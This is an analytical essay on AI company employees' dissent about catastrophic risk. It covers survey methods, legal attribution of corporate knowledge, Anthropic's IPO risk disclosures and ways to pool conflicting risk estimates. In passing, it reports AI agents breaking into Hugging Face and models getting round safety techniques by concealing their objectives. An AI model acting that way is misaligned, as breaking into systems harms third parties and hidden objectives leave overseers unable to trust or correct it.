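Far more employees have spoken out since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter, and about 120 signed that summer's statement supporting California's AI bill, while 1,386 signed "Pacing the Frontier". Company growth explains part of the increase. If the leading companies had all doubled their staff each year, as OpenAI reportedly did, they would have had four times as many employees after two years, but "Pacing the Frontier" drew more than eleven times as many signatures as the California statement. However, the three documents asked for different things, and the signatories of the first two included former employees.

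People also began to speak under their own names. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind publicly described their fears or called for a slowdown while still employed. David Robinson, a prominent member of OpenAI's safety systems team, quit later that month and wrote in The Atlantic about the company's "unimpeded optimism".

It is harder to tell whether more people became worried or whether people who were already worried became more willing to speak. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that insiders had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Coxon's colleagues, who said they had been making his points all along, fit the second explanation. Coxon himself described a gradual change that "eventually kind of snapped",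 with the Hugging Face attack adding to his concern.

There is also some evidence that beliefs changed. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". Mills' sources said that recent advances in unreleased models had shocked researchers. I think the staff closest to the models probably did become more worried, because the summer's incidents gave them new evidence. It is unclear whether the change spread to sales or finance.

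The October dismissals may have reduced visible dissent. If employees now say less in public, outsiders could be wrongly reassured by their silence just when people inside have more to worry about.

### What a survey would need

No published survey settles these questions. AIWI's survey asked about whistleblowing, not about how likely employees thought a catastrophe was. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network and later invited anyone at a leading AI company to take part. People who know a whistleblowing charity, or answer its public call, are unlikely to be typical employees. In the interview, Koch gave percentages but not the number of respondents.

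A better survey would start from a complete staff list for each company. An independent body would draw names at random, including enough people from safety, research, sales and management to report each group separately. If 400 people chosen this way all answered, the share who gave a particular answer would be accurate to within about five percentage points. But if most of those invited didn't reply, even a very large number of replies might mislead. The organisers would need to follow up with people who didn't answer, and publish how many never did. They should also survey people who left in the past year, because some worried employees leave.

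The survey should ask employees how likely they think a specified harm is, which an internal record of forecasts would also cover, and whether they have ever held back a concern, and from whom. Surveying a new random sample every six months would help show whether an incident like the Hugging Face attack had changed employees' views or only made them more willing to voice them.

Employees must also believe that nobody can trace their answers. The survey body could send each person a single-use code and keep the codes apart from the replies. It could also use a method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether she puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 above 10%. She says yes if the coin lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little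 about her view, because about half of the respondents have to give that answer.

The organisers can still work out the total. If a share *t* of the staff would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

½ + *t*/2

so 60% saying yes means that about 20% of the staff really put the chance that high. Privacy has a price, because the coin adds noise. With 400 respondents the margin of error on that 20% is about ten points instead of four, and getting back to four would take 2,400 people.

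The method could also measure the hidden part directly. The organisers would ask half of the sample the ordinary way and give the other half the coin. If 12% admitted to the view when asked directly and the coin method put the true figure at 20%, then about two in five of the people who held it were concealing it, allowing for the margin of error. (This version protects the worried better than the calm, since anyone who says no has plainly told the truth. A die that sometimes forces a "no" would protect both.)

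To allow a survey of their staff, the companies would have to hand over staff lists and give up the kind of veto Anthropic held over METR's review. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, who might be well placed to run the survey. The assessors would also need a guarantee that they could return the following year, because an assessor who depends on the company for access has its own reasons to keep quiet.

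## When internal disagreement makes a public risk statement misleading in law

An AI company that surveyed its staff about catastrophic risk and kept the results secret would not usually break the law. But it might if it then told the public that the risk was very low. Whether that statement was illegal could depend on what the company knew or believed, and a company has no mind for a court to examine. Judges and lawmakers therefore need rules of *attribution*, which treat one person's knowledge or statement as the company's.

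The rules differ because they apply to laws with different purposes. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers at Meridian had used the company's funds to buy a large stake in a listed firm without telling Meridian's board. New Zealand law required anyone who knowingly held such a stake to disclose it. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that the chief investment officer's knowledge counted as Meridian's. Otherwise a board could have avoided the duty by ignoring what its managers bought.

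### Whose knowledge counts

English courts have traditionally judged a company's criminal liability only by the people at its top. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packets and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager should have noticed. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco because the manager of one shop among hundreds was not part of the company's "directing mind and will", which meant roughly the board and anyone it had given its full powers.

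This rule favours large companies, whose leaders rarely handle the details. In 2018 the courts stopped a fraud prosecution of Barclays because even the bank's chief executive lacked the board's full authority over the deals in question.

Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If a senior manager commits fraud or another listed economic offence while acting within their authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business, so an AI company's head of safety could well be one. But the Act attributes only crimes to the company, so a reassuring statement that the chief executive sincerely makes does not become fraud under the Act merely because the head of safety privately disbelieves it.

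American courts have sometimes attributed much more knowledge to companies. In 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller sums. The bank was legally required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but didn't report these. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a different part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved that instruction and upheld the bank's conviction.

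Under this doctrine of collective knowledge, a court would treat an AI company as knowing all the facts needed to recognise a danger, even if three teams each held one of them and never talked. But risk estimates can't be added together the way facts can. If one tester puts a risk at 2% and another at 20%, the doctrine attributes both sets of test results to the company but doesn't determine the company's own estimate. Courts are also reluctant to find guilty intent by combining what several innocent employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), an appeals court refused to let the government prove in this way that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

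To prove securities fraud, investors must show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. Federal appeals courts disagree about whose state of mind counts. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), one court looked only at the officials who had made or approved the statement or supplied material for it. In *Teamsters v. Dynex* (2008), another said that investors could sometimes show the company's intent without identifying any guilty individual. Judge Richard Posner gave an extreme example that year in *Makor v. Tellabs*. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, somebody senior must have known. In a 2014 case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, a third court followed *Southland* but also counted directors and senior managers who recklessly tolerated the falsehood.

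Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a safeguard fails one time in five. She tells her manager, but the executives never hear of it, and they announce that the safeguard works.

| Rule | Whose mind counts | Does the failed test count against the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | The board and those with its full powers | No |
| Senior managers (2023 Act) | A senior manager who commits a listed offence | Only if her manager is senior enough and himself commits fraud |
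| Purpose of the law (*Meridian*) | Whoever the particular law needs to reach | Probably, if the law aims to make companies disclose test results |
| Collective knowledge (*Bank of New England*) | All employees, within their jobs | Yes, as a fact the company knew |
| Makers of the statement (*Southland*) | Those who made, approved or supplied material for it | Only if she or her manager did one of these |
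| Inference from the facts (*Dynex*, *Tellabs*) | Senior people, whom investors need not identify | Only if the failure was too serious for them to have missed |

In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), investors in a maker of surgical gowns alleged that employees had known the gowns were failing tests while the company advertised the highest level of protection. An appeals court rejected the claim. It didn't treat the employees' knowledge as the company's for the purposes of fraud, because the investors hadn't connected those employees to the company's statements or shown that they had told senior executives about the failures.

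### Sincere opinions that mislead

People who buy shares in a public offering have less to prove. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a misleading registration statement, the filing that contains its prospectus, even if nobody meant to mislead. A director can defend herself by showing that she investigated reasonably and believed, on good grounds, that the statement was true. The company has no such defence, so its liability depends on what the statement said.

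A statement of opinion is harder to judge than a statement of fact. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors in 2005 that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking illegal kickbacks from drug companies. Pension funds that had bought shares sued, and in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) the US Supreme Court explained when an opinion in a registration statement violates Section 11.

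An opinion is an untrue statement of fact if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it contains a false fact, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. "We believe the risk is low because our safeguards stopped every attack" is false if one attack got through, whatever the speaker believes about the risk. The pension funds suing Omnicare hadn't accused it of insincerity, so the Supreme Court didn't have to decide whose sincerity counts when the speaker is a company.

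A sincere opinion can also mislead by what it leaves out. Readers of a formal filing assume that the company formed its opinion in a sensible way. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, they assume it consulted a lawyer. The Court said the statement could mislead if the company had not consulted one, had ignored its lawyers' advice or knew that the government took the opposite view.

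But the company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. The Court gave the example of a junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal while six more senior colleagues approve it. The company can leave out his doubts, even if he later proves to be right, because investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. They also read the opinion alongside any warnings and qualifications in the filing. The Court said that identifying an omission serious enough to mislead would be "no small task" for investors.

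The funds suing Omnicare said a company lawyer had warned that one contract carried a heightened legal risk. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to consider this warning in context, including the lawyer's status and expertise.

### "We believe the risk is very low"

Suppose an AI company states in its prospectus, "we believe the risk is very low", referring to the risk that its newest model will cause a catastrophe. The chief executive sincerely believes this.

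If one junior tester puts the chance at 20% and six senior colleagues who have seen the same results put it below 1%, the case is almost exactly the Court's example of the junior lawyer, and the company can leave out her estimate. The answer is less certain if she ran the only relevant test and her colleagues never looked at it. Seniority is then a poor guide to expertise, and readers would assume that the company's experts had studied its test results before it gave an opinion about them.

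Now suppose the whole safety team had sent the chief executive a memo before the filing, putting the chance at 10% and explaining why. Readers would assume that a company with a safety team had consulted it and hadn't simply overruled it. The sentence would probably mislead them by omission, even though the chief executive believes it. The company could have avoided this by adding that its safety team thought the risk was much higher.

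The company would still have some defences. The team might have objected to the release in its memo without disputing the estimate. The company might have fixed the fault the team described, or consulted equally qualified outsiders who disagreed with the team. An investor would have to address these possibilities, because *Omnicare* requires her to identify particular facts that made the opinion misleading, and proof that the team was upset isn't enough.

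The omission must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. For uncertain events, American courts weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. Suppose investors take "very low" to mean 1%, the team's estimate is 10%, and a catastrophe would make the shares worthless. At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's offering, the expected loss rises from 83 cents to $8.30, and an increase of 9% of the share price would matter to most investors. This calculation includes harm to everyone else only where it would cost the company money.

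Chakravorti (2026) objects to that limit in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus about the risks to the public. The State of AI, in a commentary published before the filing, pointed out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, and that competent lawyers could call human extinction either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error. I think lawyers would have less trouble classifying a smaller catastrophe, since one that killed a thousand people could bankrupt the company, and its surviving shareholders could sue.

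The law also gives companies an incentive to keep internal disagreement out of writing and to say less about risk in public. A written objection from the safety team is good evidence against the company, so a cautious lawyer may advise staff to raise doubts by telephone. The lawyer may also advise the company not to give any public opinion on the risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can.

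### California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 goes beyond protecting investors. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The rule doesn't apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

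SB 53 doesn't specify to whom a statement must be material. A court could ask what would matter to a regulator, a customer or someone living near a possible target. A 10% chance of a disaster might matter more to any of them than to a shareholder with a diversified portfolio.

The exception doesn't specify whose good faith counts either. The law forbids the developer to mislead, so the good faith should be the developer's, but a developer can act in good faith only through its people. In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had excused a model from a safety review. Suppose she had believed him and, under a law like SB 53, had announced that no review was needed. She would have spoken in good faith, but whether OpenAI had would depend on whether the court considered her beliefs, Altman's or those of the lawyers,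 who knew they hadn't excused the model.

The beliefs that should count are probably those of the people who approved the statement and those who supplied its content, as in *Southland*. If a court looked only at the person who signed, a company could avoid liability by having its least informed executive sign everything. And an honest statement could be found misleading because of one doubtful salesperson who had no part in it if every employee had to believe it.

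The second half of the exception makes this choice less important. A sincere statement must also have been reasonable under the circumstances, which presumably include what the safety staff had found. California's Civil Code already treats a principal as having notice of whatever its agent knows and should, in good faith and with ordinary care, pass on. That rule clearly covers a tester's failed result. In the example of the safety team's memo, the chief executive's sincerity would satisfy the first condition, but the company would still have to show that calling the risk "very low" was reasonable with the memo on file.

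A factual claim about staff opinion is legally riskier than an opinion about the danger, because it can be false even if the company is sincere about the overall risk. For example, Anthropic claimed that none of the staff it surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold, which METR judged inaccurate. It would be hard to call the error material, though, since METR agreed that the risk was very low and Anthropic had published the original split of answers elsewhere.

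The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. Under that wording, a case could have depended entirely on whose knowledge counted as the company's. Lawmakers have since rewritten the act to largely follow California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

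Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Negligence is enough for a fine. If the Commission asked for all internal assessments of a model and the company left out the safety team's memo, the answer would be incomplete even if the executives thought the memo was nonsense.

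### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Before the prospectus came out, it was unclear how the company would address its employees' fears, which had become front-page news in September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word the risk that the company might end civilisation. The State of AI warned that if Anthropic played down the danger, one of its senior researchers, Evan Hubinger, would be on record contradicting the filing.

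Anthropic avoided making a misleading statement by reporting the fears without adopting or rejecting them. Its prospectus says that concerns about catastrophic or existential risk have come from "both within our organization" and from outside researchers, regulators and others, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. As thezvi noticed, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence is true and discloses that some people at Anthropic are worried, but it doesn't say how many, how senior they are or whether the company agrees with them.

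Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The filing's phrase "within our organization" therefore understates how senior one of the worried people is. An investor would still struggle to show that the phrase misled her, because Amodei's figures were public and the filing contains no reassuring estimate that they contradict.

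Anthropic also benefits from having written in October that employees had already come to fear its technology. A risk factor can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility, as an appeals court held in 2021 in a case about a privacy flaw that Google's parent company had kept quiet. Anthropic would have made that mistake if it had written that employees "may" come to fear its technology.

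The prospectus discloses more about weaknesses in the evidence. Nolan reports that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic also says that Claude does a growing share of its safety research and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. Under *Omnicare*, such warnings make it harder to claim that the company overstated the basis for its opinions, because investors who read them know that a future statement such as "we believe this model is safe" may rest on weak tests.

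The filing reports one other internal disagreement, over whether Anthropic's models might have moral status. Anthropic says the outcome of this debate could affect its business, but does not say which side its leaders take.

Anthropic's prospectus makes it fairly clear that the judgment of the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will prevail. The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders can't outvote either, and thezvi reads the filing as meaning that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. On his reading, Anthropic will also let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't otherwise slow down on its own, and any further measures must apply to the whole industry.

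On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to take as long as safety required and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times. The pledge and the filing are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would delay an unsafe model but wouldn't slow down just to give the world more time. The pledge wasn't part of the registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't cover it. The rule against securities fraud does cover it, but investors would have to show that he didn't mean the pledge or knew of plans that contradicted it.

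Claims about a company's character carry even less legal risk. In a letter in the filing, quoted by Boston 25 News, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization." But three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Investors probably couldn't sue over the difference, because courts treat general self-praise as puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court dismissed a claim based on a health insurer's broad statements about its commitment to following the rules, although regulators had found serious failings.

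The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made a similar complaint the day before the listing. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, it accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win investors' confidence while quietly retreating from earlier commitments. The signatories also questioned Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. But Anthropic had announced that change in February, so investors can't easily claim that the company hid it.

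### OpenAI's filing and the cases so far

No regulator appears to have penalised either company for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53's closest test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If the wording was ambiguous, the good-faith exception would probably protect OpenAI, since a company can reasonably misjudge how others will read an unclear sentence. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exception if its own safety staff had read the sentence as the Midas Project did and told managers so before the release.

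A coalition of advocacy groups is also suing Anthropic and other AI developers. Moran describes the suit as alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The complaint is about what the companies built, not what they said, but "knowingly" again raises the question of whose knowledge counts as the company's. A judge who combined what all the employees knew could much more easily find that a company acted knowingly than one who considered only what the board knew.

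The draft prospectus OpenAI submitted in June 2026 is still secret, and Altman has since signalled that the listing won't go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If OpenAI proceeds, it must publish the filing and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Outsiders could then compare what OpenAI's lawyers wrote about catastrophic risk before and after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

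## How an outsider can combine or discount conflicting judgments

Regulators, customers and rival companies usually have to act before a court can establish what an AI company knew. They rely on official statements, leaks and resignation letters, which may give very different figures for the same risk. Which figure they should use depends on what they want to find out. An outsider predicting whether OpenAI will release a model next month needs the estimate of whoever has the authority to release it, while judging how dangerous the model is requires the evidence of everyone who has studied it. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine probabilities, likewise find that no method suits every purpose.

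Anyone modelling competition between AI developers needs both the leadership's risk estimate and the safety team's. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, the head of safety puts it at 20%, and the chief executive will release the model if their own estimate is below 5%. A modeller who averages the two estimates gets 11% and wrongly predicts that the company will hold back. Using 2% throughout would let the modeller predict the release correctly, but it may badly understate the expected harm.

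### Vetoes and overrides

The chief executive's estimate isn't always the one that predicts a release. For example, a company's executives might put the risk at 2%, its board at 10% and its safety staff at 25%, while all three agree to release only if the risk is below 5%.

| Rule | Estimate that decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three can block a release | The highest, 25% | The company holds back |
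| Two of the three must approve | The middle one, 10% | The company holds back |
| Any of the three can order a release | The lowest, 2% | The company releases |

A company behaves like its most worried member if everyone has a veto, and like its least worried if a single body can override the others. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. If that means both must agree, the higher of their two risk estimates predicts whether the company will release a model. OpenAI's chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group's concern is a poor predictor of the decision unless it changes the chief executive's mind or the board steps in.

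Internal rules also affect the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors tends to decide for all of them. The usual calculation treats each company as one actor. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, analysed something closer to the AI industry, which they called a "polyarchy of hierarchies". A project needs the approval of only one firm, but within that firm every reviewer must approve it. If each of *n* reviewers at each of *m* firms has a chance *p* of approving, the chance that some firm goes ahead is

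1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ

The table below compares this rule with three others, for five companies whose reviewers each approve a harmful model 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time.

| Rule inside each company | A given company releases a harmful model | At least one of the five does | A given company releases a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 41% | 90% |
| All three reviewers must approve | 0.1% | 0.5% | 73% |
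| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 13% | 97% |
| Any one of three can approve | 27% | 79% | 99.9% |

If any of three people at a company can release a model, five such companies are equivalent to fifteen separate actors. If all three must approve instead, the five companies together are less likely to release a harmful model than a single company run by one person, and at least one of them will still release a safe model more than 99% of the time. A modeller therefore needs to know how each company decides before counting the actors.

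The figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but colleagues who read the same test report don't. If a flawed test misleads everyone at a company one time in twenty, the 0.5% in the table rises to about 23%.

Vetoes can also make a company too cautious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the curse works in reverse when any one person can spoil a plan. Its example is the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him, and who stayed there because one giantess refused. If ten reviewers each have a veto and each independently objects to a safe model 10% of the time, they will block about 65% of safe models.

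In Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, whether a company should require a second approval depends on what it should do when two reviewers disagree. Suppose 95% of models are safe and the company gains 10 by releasing one, while 5% are harmful and it loses 1,000 by releasing one. If reviewers are right 90% of the time about both kinds, a split is equally likely for either, so it gives no new information about whether the model is safe. Releasing after a split would gain 9.5 and lose 50 on average, so the company should require both approvals. If the loss were only 100, one approval would be enough. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz also worked out how much agreement a committee should require, given the same trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones.

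An executive who can override her colleagues can correct for her own optimism. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that she estimate the value of going ahead as if everyone else opposed it, since that is when her decision matters. In their model, each of two actors should act only if she estimates the action's value to be at least about half a standard deviation above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

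### Linear and logarithmic pooling

An outsider can estimate the danger itself by *pooling*, which means using a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one. Suppose the executives put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, the safety staff at 20% and the board at 5%. The outsider gives the executives and the safety staff a weight of 0.4 each, and the board 0.2.

*Linear pooling* takes the weighted average:

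0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 9.8%

*Logarithmic pooling*, also known as geometric pooling, multiplies instead of adding. The three estimates are equivalent to odds of 49 to 1, 4 to 1 and 19 to 1 against a catastrophe. Raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

49⁰·⁴ × 4⁰·⁴ × 19⁰·² ≈ 14.9

Odds of 14.9 to 1 against are equivalent to a probability of about 6.3%.

The formulas differ most when somebody's estimate is very low. If the executives cut theirs from 2% to 0.1%, the linear result falls only to 9.0%, but the logarithmic one falls to about 2.0%, which is below a 5% limit. A single estimate of zero would make the logarithmic result zero no matter what the others thought, so the method can't be used if anyone gives one. A NASA manager in effect did so when he first told Feynman that his confidence in the shuttle's engines was 100%.

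Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better, however. Suppose everyone learns of a test result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The executives should move from 2% to about 7.5%, the safety staff from 20% to 50%, and the board from 5% to about 17%. The linear average of the new estimates is 26.5%. But an outsider who averaged the old estimates first, then adjusted the resulting 9.8% for the test, would get 30.3%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 21% either way. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, warn that when the order of pooling and updating matters, someone can influence the result by choosing when to disclose information. A company that wanted a low linear average would circulate this test result before asking for estimates.

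Dietrich and List cite a theorem in favour of linear pooling. When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that both keeps any opinion everyone shares and bases the pooled probability of each event solely on people's probabilities for that event. This means nobody can change the pooled chance of a cyberattack by adding a question about biological weapons.

But each person's weight has to be the same for every event, which is awkward when people have different specialities. Suppose a biologist gives 10% to a biological disaster, 2% to a cyber disaster and 88% to neither, while a security engineer gives 1%, 20% and 79%. If an outsider uses each specialist's figure for her own subject and averages the two for "neither", the total is 113.5%. People's own estimates often don't add up to 100% either. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes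 that geometric pooling still produces a consistent result from such estimates, while linear pooling typically doesn't.

An outsider also has to decide whether to pool the groups' conclusions or the steps that lead to them. Suppose the executives think that each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, the safety staff think each has a 50% chance, and both groups regard the failures as independent. Averaging their figures with equal weights gives each safeguard a 30% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives a 9% chance that both fail. Averaging the groups' own figures for a double failure, 1% and 25%, gives 13%. An outsider who uses linear pooling, or weighted averaging, should prefer the 13%, because if one safeguard fails, that is evidence that the safety staff were right and the other is more likely to fail too.

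### Shared evidence and weights

Linear and logarithmic pooling always give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates. This makes sense when everyone has the same evidence and interprets it differently. If three testers read the same report and each put a risk at 5%, the combined estimate should be 5%.

Now suppose the three began at 1%, and each ran a different, independent test that raised her estimate to 5%. Each test multiplied the odds of a catastrophe by about 5.2, from 1 in 99 to 1 in 19. Together, the tests multiply the odds by about 141, which raises the probability to roughly 59%. Dietrich and List call this *multiplicative pooling* and recommend it when each person's evidence is private, apart from some background that everyone shares.

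Using multiplicative pooling on shared evidence would be a bad mistake, because an outsider who counted one report three times would put the risk at 59% when it should be 5%. Most AI companies probably have some evidence that everybody has seen and some that only one team has. Dietrich and List say that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is justified when some members share evidence that others lack. An outsider should therefore try to learn who has seen which evidence before choosing a formula.

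The executives and the board in the earlier example may be relying on the same management summary. If so, the outsider could treat them as one source, giving each a weight of 0.25 and the safety staff 0.5. This change in weights alone raises the linear result from 9.8% to about 11.8% and the logarithmic one from 6.3% to about 8.3%.

Weights can matter more than the choice of formula. The linear average is 4.1% with a weight of 0.8 on the executives and 0.1 on each of the others, but 16.7% if the safety staff get the 0.8 instead. An outsider who wants an accurate estimate should give more weight to those with better evidence and a better forecasting record, even though equal weights are fair to the people asked.

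Philosophers have long debated how much weight to give the judgments of epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss David Christensen's example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads, one getting $43 a share and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become less confident and treat the two answers as equally likely, and Adam Elga also defends giving peers equal weight. Thomas Kelly replies that how far each should move depends on all the evidence, including how good each person's original reasons were.

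Safety staff and executives are seldom peers in this sense, because they have seen different things. An outsider can still use Christensen's rule that people should judge why someone disagrees with them without relying on the reasoning in dispute. If he thinks the risk is 1%, he shouldn't dismiss a tester as an alarmist just because she says 20%. He needs a separate reason, such as a record of false alarms. The rule has limits, though. Jennifer Lackey argues that we should stop treating a colleague as a peer if he insists that two and two don't make four.

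Elkin and Pettigrew quote the statistician L. J. Savage's view that two reasonable people with the same evidence can hold different degrees of confidence. If he is right, a lasting split over catastrophic risk, even between true peers, doesn't show that anyone is being dishonest.

Elkin and Pettigrew also describe methods that keep a range instead of producing one number. In the earlier example, that range would be 2% to 20%. A regulator who would require the same safeguards at 2% as at 20% doesn't need to pool the estimates.

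Bostrom and his co-authors note that a vote among those able to build a dangerous technology would favour going ahead, because it would leave out people who could have worked towards it but chose not to. The same bias affects risk estimates that an outsider collects only from AI companies, since some researchers stay away from these companies because they think the work is too dangerous.

### Estimating hidden dissent

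Outsiders seldom know what everyone inside a company thinks, and usually hear from only a few people. Suppose four members of a safety team of 100 have publicly said that their company underestimates a risk. If *k* people have spoken, and each dissenter had a chance *s* of speaking, a simple estimate of the total number of dissenters is

*k* / *s*

If half of all dissenters speak, there are about eight, a small minority of the team. If only one in twenty does, there are about 80, which is most of the team. The public evidence is the same in both cases, so the estimate depends on *s*, which outsiders usually have to guess.

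Four speakers is also a small sample. Even if an outsider knew that one dissenter in twenty speaks, any number of dissenters from 23 to 100 would be consistent with the evidence by the usual statistical standard. A team with 23 dissenters would produce four or more speakers about one time in forty, and a team in which all 100 disagreed could easily produce only four. A survey that compared ordinary answers with answers protected by a coin toss would help to estimate *s*, but some people who admit a doubt on a form will not repeat it to a reporter.

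Employees who speak publicly may not be typical of those who don't. Bénabou and Vellodi (2024), in *(Pro-) Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, modelled people who try something risky and can add their experience to a public record. When initial uncertainty is high, only those with extreme experiences report them. If the same is true of AI employees, the number of public dissenters may help to estimate the total number of dissenters, but their average risk estimate would be a poor guide to what those who stay silent think.

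One employee can also go public alone, so in a large company the most worried person is likely to do it first. Suppose the true risk is 5% and honest errors scatter employees' estimates around it, with about two thirds between 2% and 12.5%. If those errors are normally distributed in log odds, the highest estimate will typically be about 39% among 100 people and 57% among 1,000. One employee's alarming estimate from a company of thousands is therefore weak evidence about the risk, unless she explains what she has seen.

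### Interpreting silence

Silence from a company's employees could mean that few of them are worried or that many are afraid to speak. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a team is equally likely to contain 30 dissenters or 3, then learns that none has spoken. If each dissenter independently speaks with probability *s*, the chance that all *N* of them stay quiet is (1 − *s*)ᴺ.

| Chance that each dissenter speaks | Chance that 30 all stay quiet | Chance that 3 all stay quiet | Chance that there are 30, given silence |
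|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 55% | 94% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 51% | 0.2% |

Silence is good evidence of agreement only where people lose little by speaking up. If the chance that there are 30 dissenters starts at 50%, silence lowers it to about 37% where people rarely speak up, and to about 0.2% where speaking up is easier.

The outsider often doesn't know which row applies. If she thinks both rows equally likely, silence lowers the chance of 30 dissenters to 27%. It also raises the chance that speaking is difficult from 50% to about 74%, so she should be almost as ready to conclude that people are afraid as that they agree.

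These calculations assume that employees decide separately, but colleagues talk to one another. Suppose that 30 dissenters would form three groups of ten, that three dissenters would form a single group, and that the members of a group speak together or not at all. If each group has a 20% chance of speaking and nobody speaks, there is now a 39% chance that there are 30 dissenters, instead of 0.2%.

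Group resignations cause the opposite mistake. If ten people resign together and an outsider assumes that each acted independently with a 20% chance of speaking, she will estimate that there are 50 dissenters. But if the ten decided together, their resignation is closer to a single piece of evidence, and there may be no other dissenters.

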